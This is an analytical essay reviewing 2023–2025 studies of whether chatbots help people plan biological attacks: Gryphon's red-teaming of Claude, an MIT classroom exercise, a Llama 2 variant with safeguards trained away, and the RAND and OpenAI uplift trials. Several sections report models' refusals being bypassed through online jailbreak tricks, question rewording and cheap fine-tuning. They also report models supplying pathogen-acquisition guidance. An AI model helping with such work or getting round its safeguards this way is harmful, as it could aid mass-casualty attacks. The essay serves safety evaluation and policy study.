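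*Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, an August 2023 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, offers a likely reason for such a large number. Amodei explained that a model's chance of getting a sum right may rise from one in a million to one in a thousand long before the model appears able to do arithmetic. If a model is right once in a thousand tries, a tester who asks ten times has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing even one correct answer. A tester who asks 10,000 times can expect about ten, enough to notice a rise from one version to the next.

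### Right once, or right every time

Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows how consistently it answers correctly. A model that is right only some of the time can still answer the question, but to guide a novice it has to be right at every step the novice relies on.

Suppose a model answers any given question correctly 20 per cent of the time, and each answer is independent of the others. The chance of at least one right answer in ten tries is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent, so a tester who counts a question as answered if any of the ten replies is good will usually give the model credit. But if a weapons effort needs five correct answers and the user asks for each of them once, the chance that all five are right is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent.

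| Accuracy on each question | At least one right answer in ten tries | Five needed answers all right, asked once each |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 3% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 59% |

As accuracy rises above 50 per cent, the middle column barely changes, while the last column rises from 3 to 59 per cent. A list of questions the model "can" answer would therefore show little progress, even though the improvement could make a very large difference to an attacker.

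A real user can also ask each question ten times, but the benefit depends on what the user knows. Someone who can recognise the correct reply among ten will find all five answers about 57 per cent of the time, even with the model that is right on only one try in five (0.893⁵ ≈ 0.57). A novice who gets ten different replies has no good way to choose among them. An unreliable model may therefore be quite useful to a trained scientist but nearly useless to a novice, the user OpenAI and Anthropic worried about most.

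These figures depend on an assumption of independence that is certainly too simple. A model that has learned a common error from its training text may repeat it every time, and asking again will not help. Accuracy also differs from step to step. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time on four steps and 10 per cent on the fifth, its average is 78 per cent, but it completes the chain only about 8 per cent of the time. An average over the whole rubric would hide this, so the most informative result would be accuracy on each question. Neither Gryphon nor Anthropic has published those figures.

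Ten tries are also too few to establish that a model is reliable. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time will get ten out of ten about one time in nine, and a tester could easily mistake it for one that is nearly always right. Yet a model that is right 95 per cent of the time would be more than twice as likely as the 80 per cent model to get through five steps without an error.

### What Gryphon and Anthropic found

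Casagrande reported that the models often made mistakes and invented answers, but that they answered almost all of the questions correctly at least sometimes, and some critical ones nearly always. They gave useful, accurate and detailed information at every step of the path.

The help the models could give depended on the user's training. Experienced scientists could learn about stages that an ordinary scientific career doesn't cover, such as preparing an agent for release and planning the attack. People with less training could get help choosing and obtaining a pathogen, getting past access controls, and solving laboratory problems. For people with very little skill, the models could even suggest which virus would be easiest to pursue.

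Anthropic was more guarded, reporting that its models could sometimes produce expert-level knowledge but did not do so often in most of the areas it studied. The two accounts are compatible, since a model that is right one time in five will answer most questions "at least sometimes". They may also describe different models. Semafor reported that Casagrande's team had evaluated Claude and other language models, and he wrote five months after Anthropic, when Gryphon had several developers as clients.

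Amodei described the "missing" steps more broadly to Patel than he had to the Senate. He said some were scattered across many textbooks and others were implicit, such as knowing what had gone wrong from the way a procedure failed. The stronger version of the worry about biology concerns only the implicit steps. Amodei said the models mostly could not yet supply the key missing pieces, though they sometimes could, and that hallucination was "the thing that's keeping us safe".

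The best evidence for the stronger version came from a member of Gryphon's team who had done postdoctoral research in a laboratory studying a virus capable of causing a pandemic. This person found that the models could solve common problems in working with that virus at the level of a postdoctoral researcher. The result is striking because such troubleshooting is supposed to come from experience. But it was one specialist's judgement about one virus, and common problems are the ones scientists are most likely to have discussed in print or online.

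Anthropic also thought that models without safeguards could speed up an attacker who already had the internet, and could enable tasks that the attacker would otherwise fail at, though both effects were probably small at the time. The testing could not establish this, because it had no group working with the internet alone. In the same post, Anthropic listed a comparison with a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run. Casagrande described the limits more clearly when he told the Senate that the study could not determine whether the knowledge was enough to enable an attack, or whether a chatbot was a better source of it than a search engine or a library. Gryphon's later work with RAND and OpenAI addressed the second question.

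Amodei testified that the officials and private research institutes Anthropic had briefed all found the results "disquieting". This is some evidence that the findings were serious, but nobody outside those briefings can check it. Anthropic declined to add anything when Semafor asked about the experiments in November 2023.

### The two-to-three-year forecast

On 25 July 2023 Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that existing models could fill in some of the difficult steps "incompletely and unreliably". He said a straightforward extrapolation to the systems he expected in two to three years suggested a substantial risk that they would fill in all the missing pieces, unless developers added safeguards. That could greatly increase the number of people able to carry out a large-scale biological attack, he said. Anthropic publicly repeated the two-to-three-year estimate the next day and contrasted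 it with "five or more" years.

The forecast rested mainly on the comparison with simulated older models, which had done significantly worse on Gryphon's questions. Anthropic also saw signs that larger models were more capable in biology, and it expected models to benefit from outside tools. Amodei explained the wider reasoning in his testimony, where he said that one can roughly measure an AI system's power by multiplying the number of chips used in training, their speed, and the efficiency of the training methods. The growth rates he gave for the three imply that this product increases by a factor of about 6 to 20 each year.

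Extrapolating from that figure to a particular skill is much less reliable. Amodei told Patel, in another context, that a model's average success at predicting text improves extremely regularly as models grow, but that specific abilities are very hard to predict. He compared this to the difference between average weather and the weather on one day. Solving a laboratory problem is one such ability. The older models' results show an upward trend, but they cannot show when it would reach the level a novice needs, or whether the hardest steps would improve as fast as the rest.

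Amodei did not present the forecast as a certainty. When Patel asked whether the worry might look foolish later, as OpenAI's caution over its GPT-2 model in 2019 did to some people, he answered that the chance was not 100 per cent and "could be 50-50". The written testimony omitted this qualification and included only the description of a substantial risk.

Casagrande expected the danger sooner. He wrote in December 2023 that a study done a year earlier would probably have found the risk low, because models then did not understand scientific concepts, and that one done a year later might find models that could truly aid misuse. He argued that the models' errors were the main protection and that newer models made fewer of them. His forecast follows from Gryphon's results only if the remaining errors are the same kind as those that had already disappeared.

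The period Amodei named ran from July 2025 to July 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 slightly before that, in May 2025, with stricter protections aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which it described as a precaution. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the company could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. Within a year, Claude had gone from below expert level to well above it on a test of solving problems in virology, the skill that had impressed Gryphon's postdoctoral researcher.

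Tests with people gave more mixed results. In Anthropic's trials, people who used Claude 4 models without safeguards wrote better plans for acquiring a weapon, with substantially fewer critical failures, than people who had only the internet. A 2024 laboratory trial with eight participants and basic procedures found no sign of uplift. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had stopped several scientists from using its models for research that could have aided biological weapons. The company could not tell whether the research was legitimate, The New York Times reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

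Amodei was therefore right that models would soon be able to supply much more of the important information. None of these results shows that a model could fill in every missing step for someone doing the laboratory work, which is what he had warned of. His forecast also applied only if safeguards were not added. Anthropic added them, so the absence of an attack would not refute it.

### Mitigations

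Anthropic made two main changes during the project. It used constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a set of written principles, to make Claude better at distinguishing harmful from harmless uses of biology. It also added classifiers, which act as filters, to make it harder for someone to collect a series of expert answers. By July 2023, the public version of Claude included both. The company had also built systems to find and stop users who broke its rules.

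An imperfect filter can still be worth having when a user needs several correct answers in a row. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time, the chance of getting five correct answers in a row is 59 per cent. If a filter blocks half of the correct answers at random, the user gets a correct answer only 45 per cent of the time, and the chance of five in a row falls to about 2 per cent. A determined user would rephrase the question after a refusal, so the real protection would be smaller, but each further attempt also gives the company another opportunity to notice.

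Anthropic said that the changes in training "meaningfully" reduced harmful outputs, but gave no number. It also did not report how often the filters blocked legitimate biologists, which is the main drawback of such filters. The knowledge also stayed in the model, because, as Amodei told Patel, the fine-tuning methods then in use only teach a model not to show a worrying ability and do not remove it. Such safeguards do little once other people have a copy of the model and can retrain it, and Anthropic warned that attackers might adapt openly available models in this way. The company began piloting a process for telling other developers about risks and fixes, but this works only with developers who want to take part.

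### Workshops on other kinds of misuse

Gryphon's first set of questions was about making a weapon, so it could not reveal other ways of misusing biology. Anthropic therefore worked with the firm again to describe the kinds of misuse that it was most urgent to prevent its models from assisting. Gryphon held a series of workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts. They discussed which outcomes were most dangerous and which of the knowledge gaps preventing those outcomes a future model might fill.

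Besides pathogens that kill people, the list included the collapse of an ecosystem, harm to the quality of life of an ethnic minority, damage to the part of the economy that depends on biology, and intrusion into laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. It also included the risk that a model might reconstruct details that someone had deliberately removed from sensitive scientific papers. Casagrande said the purpose was to train models not to help with these things, and to keep people in AI safety from taking too narrow a view of the danger.

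More than 20 specialists contributed to the second project through its workshops, whereas a single firm had written the first questions. The specialists' opinions are a reasonable guide to what to look for, but the workshops did not test whether any model could do what they feared.

Gryphon was meanwhile developing what Rush called "Red Lines", levels of ability at which a model's risks in biology would probably outweigh its benefits. This was a larger role than writing questions, because setting a red line requires a judgement about how much risk society should accept in return for useful science. Gryphon was drafting the red lines for use by the industry that was paying for some of its work.

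### Who at Anthropic proposed biology

Casagrande's statement that Anthropic approached Gryphon is good evidence that it did, because a contractor has little reason to credit a client with the contractor's own idea. His other remarks are consistent with this: he told the Senate that the models' command of critical information had surprised and dismayed him, and he told Semafor that they were much more capable in science than he had expected. He would probably have been less surprised if he had been urging AI companies to test for this danger.

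Anthropic's post describes biology as a "test project". The company's larger aim was a repeatable method for examining many threats to national security, and it hoped the same approach would later help with problems such as AI systems that deceive people. The post cites AI researchers who had already called for tests of dangerous abilities, so the general idea came from people concerned with AI safety, who then needed a first subject. Amodei mentioned in his testimony that Jason Matheny of RAND had expressed similar concerns to the Senate, but Matheny did so in March 2023, after Gryphon had begun.

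Logan Graham is the person most clearly connected with the work. In the CV he gave to a congressional committee, Graham (2025) says that he joined Anthropic in November 2022, three months before Gryphon started, that he designed and built the first system for testing whether the most advanced models pose national security risks, and that he led the red teaming in biosecurity. Anthropic's undated page *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* says that a former UK government official led this testing, which fits him. The CV gives his title from November 2022 as head of the Frontier Red Team, but Anthropic was still building that team the following July, so he probably got the title later.

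Graham does not clearly belong to either of the two groups that might have started the tests. His doctorate was in machine learning, and he was not a biodefense professional. But from July 2020 to July 2022 he was a special adviser to the British prime minister, and his responsibilities included overseeing the country's biosecurity strategy, so he would have known biosecurity policy before he joined an AI company. He may well have proposed biology, though he claims only to have led the work. Amodei, who trained in biophysics, could also have suggested it.

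| Part of starting the test | Who | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Probably someone at Anthropic | Anthropic's description of a "test project"; Casagrande's surprise |
| First approach | Anthropic | Casagrande's Senate statement |
| Payment | Anthropic | Semafor's report that it hired Gryphon; amount unknown |
| Access to the model | Anthropic | The testers used its secure interface |
| Questions | Gryphon, after defining the threats with Anthropic | Casagrande and Anthropic |

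Neither company has explained why Anthropic chose this firm. Anthropic's July post identified Gryphon only by linking the word "experts" to the firm's website. The most likely reason is the gain-of-function study, which had made Gryphon one of the few private firms with a public record of assessing how hostile groups might use biological information. A 2020 grant had also brought the firm into contact with longtermist donors, and people at Anthropic may have heard of it that way. The need for secrecy probably mattered too. Anthropic wrote that such testing needs trusted partners and strong protection for information, and Casagrande had told federal advisers in 2015 that his method for judging deliberate threats to laboratories typically relied on classified data.

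## A classroom exercise: students and chatbots at MIT

While Gryphon's specialists were still questioning Claude, a class in Esvelt's MIT course "Safeguarding the Future" ran a much smaller test. OpenAI and Anthropic both worried most about novices, but the people who tested their models were mostly experts. At MIT, people with no training in the life sciences asked the questions, using chatbots that anyone could use. The class must have met between March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and early June, when the paper came out.

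### Three groups and one hour

Soice and colleagues divided the non-scientists, both students and instructors, into three groups of three or four. People with graduate-level science training did not take part. Each group had one computer for the chatbots, which included GPT-4 (with a limit of 25 questions), GPT-3.5, Bing, Google's Bard and several open-source models. The students could also search the web on their own devices. For 60 minutes they tried to get the chatbots to guide them through conceiving, designing and acquiring an agent likely to cause a pandemic. Each group then reported what it had found and how carefully it had to word its questions to get answers, and these reports are the paper's only evidence.

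The exercise took 9 to 12 person-hours, while Gryphon's took more than 150. If each group had its own allowance for GPT-4, the three groups together asked it at most 75 questions.

The chatbots named four viruses as possible causes of a pandemic. Two came up in all three groups, and the other two in one group each. The chatbots described in general terms how scientists obtain such viruses, pointed to published protocols, and explained how laboratories buy equipment and made-to-order DNA. They also described gaps in DNA suppliers' checks. They left out at least one thing essential for making one of the four viruses.

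The chatbots usually answered, sometimes with a warning against misuse. Two groups got past the occasional refusal with tricks that were easy to find online, and the third worded its questions so that none were refused. Soice and colleagues concluded that the usual training in refusal was inadequate.

The best-supported finding of the exercise is that novices could get past the chatbots' safeguards, since a few cases are enough to show this. Three groups are too few to show how often it would happen. If each group had only a 37 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards, all three would still succeed about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

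### How far the results support the conclusion

Soice and colleagues went much further in their abstract, concluding that once scientists credibly identify a virus capable of causing a pandemic, language models will make it accessible to many people, including some with little laboratory experience. Later in the paper, they conceded that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic, and certainly not in an hour. They attributed this mainly to the lack of a suitable virus. Three of the four viruses were unlikely to spread widely today, and the fourth was too hard for a non-scientist to make.

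For the forecast to come true, someone must first identify and publish a virus that would start a pandemic. A chatbot must then be able to take a novice from that publication to an infectious sample. The students tested only the planning for this second step, and they did not have time to ask a chatbot to take them through a protocol. Soice and colleagues argued that there was little need, because the published instructions are already so detailed. That claim is about laboratory work, which nobody in the class did. It also weakens the case against chatbots, because a chatbot can add less when the published instructions are better.

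The exercise had no group that used only a search engine, so it could not measure uplift. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review by researchers at universities and AI companies, called such a group a missing "critical baseline". The students could also use search engines throughout the hour, so some of what they reported may have come from ordinary web pages. The paper on the exercise does not separate this material from what the chatbots provided.

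The students were also unusually well prepared, because they had already heard experts discuss biological risks and knew about the idea of a deliberate pandemic. MIT's syllabus for the following year, *Safeguarding the Future* (2024), includes a session by Esvelt on how many people could assemble viruses from synthetic DNA. If the 2023 class had heard something similar before the exercise, they already knew the general route and needed the chatbots only for details, whereas a novice acting alone might not know what to ask.

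Soice and colleagues acknowledged several of these limits. They described the work as a qualitative classroom exercise without pre-registration (fixing in advance what a study will measure and how). They also had no detailed records of the conversations. Readers therefore cannot tell how many wrong or useless answers the students also received, or whether a second class would get the same results. The paper does not discuss how much the students could have found without a chatbot.

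### Reasons for publishing, and three proposals

Soice and colleagues published their results because they thought they were worrying enough that others should know about the weakness and fix it. They considered the risk of publishing tolerable because the viruses within reach were unlikely to cause a pandemic even if someone released one on purpose.

An unlikely pandemic can still have a very high expected death toll. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Esvelt supposed that one of the four viruses had a 5 per cent chance of causing a pandemic and that such a pandemic would kill 20 million people, so a single release would cause an expected one million deaths. He was willing to discuss the virus publicly because he thought few terrorists would go to so much trouble for a 95 per cent chance of failure.

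The paper's first proposal was for outside specialists in catastrophic biological risks to test every new language model larger than GPT-3 before its public release. Size turned out to be a poor criterion, because the model that Esvelt's group found easy to misuse four months later has only 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while GPT-3 has 175 billion.

The most original proposal was to remove dangerous papers from the text that developers use for training, since a model can't reveal or reason with information it lacks. Soice and colleagues estimated that removing less than 1 per cent of the publications in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, would eliminate nearly all of the risk. PubMed listed roughly 36 million items at the time, so this would mean removing fewer than about 360,000 papers, mostly in virology. Virologists and researchers in neighbouring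 fields would then get less help from the models. Soice and colleagues thought this a small loss because such help was still distant and theoretical, which is much harder to argue now.

The group later built the list. In *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse* (2025), slides for a presentation to California legislators, Esvelt explained that his team had surveyed experts about the most dangerous topics, turned the answers into keyword searches, and used them to collect the papers. The full list came to 1 per cent of PubMed. Many developers had a copy, but Esvelt did not know whether they used it to remove anything, and nobody had tested whether removal worked. He also noted that a user could undo the removal by giving the missing papers back to the model, either through further training or by pasting them into the conversation.

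The third proposal was that every company making DNA to order should screen its orders against an up-to-date list of hazards, and that contract laboratories should check the samples customers send them. This would help whether or not an attacker used a chatbot. In a later test that Esvelt described in the same slides, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped DNA fragments that together were enough to make a dangerous virus.

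### How the press and other experts reacted

Several news reports in June 2023 made the exercise sound more dramatic than it was. Business Insider's headline, *AI chatbots helped college students come up with new pandemic pathogens* (2023), was wrong because scientists already knew of all four viruses. Axios' *Another AI threat* (2023) reported that the chatbots had supplied information not commonly known among experts, but Soice and colleagues wrote that the protocols were the ones an expert would pick. Axios, MIT News and, later, Peppin and colleagues called the students undergraduates, but the paper does not. Two of its authors, Rafael Rocha and Kimberlee Cordova, were at MIT's management school and Harvard's design school, so some of the class may well have been graduate students.

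Piper (2023), in *How AI Like ChatGPT Could Be Used To Launch the Next Pandemic*, was more careful. She thought the chatbots' instructions were probably far too incomplete for anyone but a virologist to use, but doubted that society could keep relying on dangerous information being tedious to find. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, told the journal *Science* that "we need better controls at all the chokepoints". Axios reported that many leaders in the life sciences saw the talk of AI as a distraction from the ordinary failures of the COVID-19 response, such as uneven vaccine distribution.

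Later that year, Science|Business, a news service on research policy, interviewed specialists who doubted that novices were the main danger. Nazish Jeffery of the Federation of American Scientists said that the average person lacks laboratory skills that take years to learn. Oliver Crook, an Oxford researcher who builds AI tools for biology, was more worried about people with doctorates gaining access to fields outside their own. Gryphon's results fit this view, since a trained scientist can pick out the right answer from several wrong ones.

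The exercise nevertheless influenced policy. Two US senators cited it when they asked the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to look into AI and biological weapons. The Center for AI Safety cited it to support the claim that chatbots could give step-by-step instructions for creating deadly pathogens, although the students had mostly received links to instructions that scientists had already published. In the 2023 essay *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn traced several such citations and found that policy papers used the exercise as evidence that chatbots make biological attacks easier. The exercise could not show that, because it had no comparison group using search engines.

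### The follow-up on models with public weights

In October 2023 Esvelt and Soice published a second test with a larger team, in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). They studied what happens when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model privately and train it further.

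The team recruited 17 people around Boston, ranging from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, and asked them to find out how to obtain the virus behind a historical pandemic. The participants put their questions to two versions of Meta's Llama 2 side by side. The "Base" version had Meta's safeguards. Another developer had retrained the "Spicy" version to answer anything, and Gopal and colleagues had trained it further on virology papers.

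Participants had to state their pretended intention to kill openly, which no real attacker would do. This rule was meant to imitate a future model with nearly perfect safeguards. The 2023 models often answered dangerous questions that sounded innocent, but they usually refused a self-declared terrorist. Eleven of the 17 participants kept to the rule throughout.

| | Classroom exercise | Follow-up |
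|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 to 12 non-scientists | 17, from non-experts to graduate students in biology |
| Time | 1 hour | 1 to 3 hours |
| Models | Several public chatbots | Llama 2 with and without safeguards |
| Record | Groups' reports | Chat logs, marked against a checklist |
| Group with internet only | No | No |
| Complete plan | No | No, though one participant came very close |

Base almost always refused, while Spicy nearly always tried to answer. All but one participant found Spicy much more helpful. Removing the safeguards cost about $200, whereas Gopal and colleagues estimated that renting the computers to train Llama 2 from scratch would cost $3 million to $6 million. These results strongly support the paper's narrower claim that a developer who publishes a model's weights can't make its safeguards last.

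The evidence that the unguarded model was dangerous is weaker. No participant obtained all the information on the checklist for any route to the virus, although 17 people are too few to rule out occasional success. Even if one in six such users could succeed, a group of 17 would have no successes about one time in twenty. Members of the team obtained everything for one route in less than an hour, but they already knew which questions to ask and which answers to ignore.

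The follow-up also had no group that used only the internet. The team had discussed adding one and decided against it; according to Esvelt's slides, the aim was to assess uncensored models. Comparing Base with Spicy shows how much more willing a model becomes without its safeguards, but not whether the willing model is more useful than a search engine.

Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection, replying that they were not claiming the information was otherwise unattainable, only that chatbots make it quicker to understand and that people are more likely to attempt something that looks easy. This is a reasonable account of why people use chatbots. But testing a claim about speed and ease requires a comparison with a search-engine group, so the reply makes the lack of one more important. 1a3orn pointed out that someone could have made the same argument against search engines when the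 alternative was printed journals.

1a3orn went further and argued that research of this kind would always reach the same conclusion. That is fair about uplift, since neither test could have shown that chatbots gave none, but less fair about safeguards. The classroom chatbots could have refused consistently, and Spicy could have had little information to give.

In a revised version of the paper posted in November, the team added that the extra training on virology papers had not noticeably improved Spicy. 1a3orn objected that the paper reported no experiment to support this, and suggested that, if true, it strengthened the case for removing papers from training data, because a model released without virology would be hard to retrain. That does not follow, because Llama 2 had probably been trained on much of this literature already, so more training on it might add little, while a model that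 had never been trained on it could improve a great deal.

In the paper's larger conclusion, Gopal and colleagues expected future models to know more and make up less. That expectation has held up. By May 2025, Esvelt could show legislators results in which leading models outperformed virologists on practical problems in the virologists' own specialities. He added that models with public weights were still less capable.

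### Esvelt and the origin of the exercise

According to the classroom paper, Esvelt conceived the study and used GPT-4 to help draft the paper. The paper names no funder, and no AI company had to approach him or give him access. The students worked out their own questions within the task he set. The 2024 syllabus leaves one late session open for "class choice or surprise" and mentions beside it an influential result of the 2023 class. This may mean the exercise filled a similar open session, in which case the students could have had some say in the subject.

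Esvelt first became known for his work on gene drives, which make an engineered trait spread by itself through a wild species. In 2014 he proposed building them with CRISPR, a gene-editing tool. The technique might one day stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria, but one laboratory could also use it to alter an entire species. He campaigned for such research to be open to public scrutiny. He came to the opposite view about pandemics, and by 2018 he was writing about information hazards in synthetic biology, according to MIT News.

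He set out his reasoning in *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, an interview with the magazine *Asterisk* about research that searches for dangerous viruses in animals. He argued that nature holds at least 100 times as many viruses capable of causing a pandemic as ever reach people, so finding one and keeping it away from humans would prevent about a hundredth of a pandemic. But if publishing the discovery created a 1 per cent chance each year that someone would build and release the virus, the expected result over a century would be one pandemic (100 × 0.01). His group's estimates of that annual chance ranged from 0.5 to 3 per cent. He admitted that they were hard to make, because he knew of only one person in history with both the training and the will to do it.

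The argument depends on how many people can build a virus, which Esvelt put at 30,000 or more for influenza. A chatbot that could tutor novices would increase that number. The classroom exercise followed directly from what Esvelt already believed about biology, so he did not need anyone in AI safety to suggest it. The remedy in the follow-up paper came from the same thinking. Gopal and colleagues proposed that developers who release a model's weights should be liable for any catastrophe that results and should have to insure against it. In the *Asterisk* interview, Esvelt proposed the same for scientists whose research leads to mass death.

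Esvelt and Soice both listed SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, as an affiliation on the classroom paper, and so did seven of the follow-up's nine authors on theirs. Esvelt was also affiliated with the SecureDNA Foundation in Switzerland, whose system checks DNA orders for hazards without revealing either the order or the list of hazards. The connection is relevant because a rule requiring every supplier to screen would create demand for such a system, though Esvelt had built it because he already thought screening was necessary.

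"Biodefense professional" therefore only partly describes him. He had worked on the threat of deliberate pandemics for years before ChatGPT existed, but as a university inventor and campaigner, without Casagrande's career in inspections and government contracts. He later consulted for both OpenAI and Anthropic, Dance reported in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, and in 2023 he packed a box of test tubes for a demonstration at the White House.

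The label "longtermist" also partly fits. Esvelt told 80,000 Hours that he was worried about attacks that could bring down civilisation, and his course opened in 2024 with the question of what humanity might become over thousands of years. Its guests that spring included Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports much longtermist work and paid for the follow-up study, and Andrew Weber, a security specialist from the Council on Strategic Risks. But someone can want to prevent a pandemic that kills 20 million people without having a view about the distant future, and the case in the classroom paper rests entirely on such deaths.

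## Comparing people with and without a chatbot

OpenAI's experts compared GPT-4 with a search engine only informally, and neither Gryphon's work on Claude nor Esvelt's two exercises included a group that used only the internet. These tests therefore could not measure uplift. Asking users whether a chatbot helped them cannot replace a comparison. One team in RAND's study, for example, said it had got the information it needed from its chatbot, but judges gave its plan the lowest score among the 12 main teams.

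Random assignment matters as much as the comparison group. If people chose whether to use a chatbot, more motivated or technically skilled people might choose it, and their better plans would seem to result from using it.

### RAND's teams and their plans

RAND supplied 27 of the 45 people who played the attackers, and Gryphon supplied the other 18. They worked in teams of three, and RAND suggested that each main team include a strategist, someone who knew the relevant biology and someone experienced with language models. The teams planned attacks in four invented scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others each had the internet and a different chatbot, labelled A or B. RAND did not name the products because it was interested in language models generally.

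The exercise produced only written plans. Four judges with expertise in biology scored how feasible the science in each plan was, and four with expertise in security scored how feasible the operation was. Two of the eight came from RAND and two from Gryphon. The scale ran from 1, for an unworkable plan, to 9, for a flawless one. The judges scored the plans separately, met for two days to hear the reasons behind the highest and lowest scores, and then gave their final marks.

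Mouton and colleagues combined the two marks into a "viability" score by multiplying them and taking the square root. A plan with 3 for both biology and operations scores 3, while a plan with 5 and 1 scores only 2.2, although both plans' marks average 3. This method suits the subject because a plan with no working pathogen would fail even if its operations were excellent.

RAND's interim report of October 2023 described this design and gave examples of worrying chatbot answers, but left open whether the chatbots offered anything beyond what people could find on the internet. The final report, published in January 2024, gave the scores.

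| Average score (1–9) | Internet only | With chatbot A | With chatbot B | p-value, both chatbots together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 4.13 | 3.63 | 3.13 | 0.37 |
| Operations | 3.06 | 3.94 | 2.81 | 0.41 |
| Viability | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 | 0.64 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the chatbots had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05 to call a difference statistically significant, and none of these p-values is close to that. Teams with a chatbot scored an average of 0.22 points lower for viability than teams without one. No team in either condition wrote a plan that the judges considered satisfactory.

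The chat logs and interviews suggest why the chatbots helped so little. Chatbot A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. Chatbot B responded more readily, but its users had to check its answers, and one team thought it might have slowed them down. RAND did not test a model without safeguards, so its result reflects both the limits of the models' knowledge and the effect of their safeguards.

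Three extra teams showed how much the people mattered. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and they scored lowest and third-lowest of all 15 teams despite having a chatbot. The third was skilled at getting round chatbots' safeguards and scored 5.24, the highest of all. RAND attributed its success mainly to careful reading of published gain-of-function research, and its skill with safeguards apparently contributed little. Its score is also inflated, because only four judges marked the plan and they skipped the discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

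Because the teams differed so much, a study of 12 teams could detect only a large effect. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they could have detected a change of about one point in viability, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 would have required ten times as many teams. They acknowledged that their results could not rule out a risk, but they also concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the "capability frontier" of the models available in summer 2023. That conclusion is too strong for a study of this size. The low scores of the internet-only teams show that the task was hard for everyone, but they don't show that the models couldn't help with it.

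Matthew Walsh (2024) noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND's announcement said language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state group, although the study had tested only the writing of plans.

### Casagrande's different account

Casagrande, whose firm had helped design and run the study, gave the Senate a different account of its results seven weeks before RAND published them. He said that groups with a language model had planned the operational side of an attack "significantly better" than groups without one, but that the scientific side was not significantly different. He called the finding preliminary because there were few teams.

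RAND's figures support his second statement but not his first. Across both chatbots, teams with a chatbot had operational scores only 0.31 points higher than the internet-only teams. Teams with Chatbot A scored 0.88 points higher, but even that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

Casagrande may have been thinking of chatbot A alone, or using "significantly" in its everyday sense. He may also have seen an earlier set of scores, since the judges revised theirs. Adding the extra team's operational score of 5 to those of the eight main chatbot teams does not resolve the conflict, because the gap widens to about half a point, which is still not significant. Neither Casagrande nor RAND has publicly explained the discrepancy. RAND's published scores are the better evidence because readers can check the arithmetic.

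The two accounts also led to different expectations. Casagrande suggested that the models still made errors too often to produce a scientific plan with many steps, or that people unfamiliar with chatbots had used them badly. Both problems would shrink as models and users improved. Mouton and colleagues left open whether planning an attack was just beyond what the models could do or so complex that it would always be beyond them.

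### OpenAI's experiment with 100 people

OpenAI's experiment, published six days after RAND announced its result, tested individuals instead of teams and gave them short tasks with right answers. Fifty participants had doctorates in biology and professional laboratory experience. The other 50, whom OpenAI called students, had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet.

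Gryphon wrote one task for each of the five stages, from choosing an agent to releasing it. Each task concerned a different agent, so nobody could combine the answers into a plan for a real weapon. A Gryphon virologist marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4, and a second expert checked the marks. The students with GPT-4 had the ordinary version, while the experts with GPT-4 had one that did not refuse dangerous questions. Those experts worked under supervision and without their phones.

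On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Completeness, meaning how much of the necessary detail an answer included, rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. Part of the gain in completeness may arise because chatbots write long answers, while someone searching the web may find a detail and not write it down. OpenAI found no statistically significant differences and concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

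The experts' larger gain may have come from their training or from using a model that refused less, and the study's design cannot separate the two explanations. About a tenth of the students' conversations included a refusal. The students were also less typical of novices than OpenAI had intended. Their median age was 25, and about half used language models every day.

The experiment found no sign that GPT-4 saved time, although OpenAI's early testers had reported saving several hours. The two findings may not conflict, because the experiment's tasks took only 20 to 30 minutes each on average. OpenAI was surprised by how easily participants found step-by-step instructions and troubleshooting advice without a chatbot, even for quite dangerous agents.

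### The dispute over significance

OpenAI's claim that no difference was significant depended on a Bonferroni correction. A researcher who makes many comparisons, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, will probably get at least one, so the correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of comparisons. OpenAI had five measures, five tasks and two kinds of participant, or 50 possible comparisons. Correcting for all 50 would require a p-value below 0.001 instead of 0.05.

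OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested only that, without correcting for multiple comparisons. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of AI companies, argued that this was the test that mattered. He wrote that the correction is meant for researchers who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis, whereas OpenAI had set out to learn whether a chatbot made people more accurate.

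Marcus has the stronger case, though not a complete one. Accuracy was the most direct of the five measures, and OpenAI said that missing a real danger could be much worse than a false alarm. A strict correction makes such misses more likely. But OpenAI did not report having chosen accuracy as its main measure in advance, and the correction guards against picking one measure after seeing the results. Marcus himself wanted a larger study with a single test fixed beforehand.

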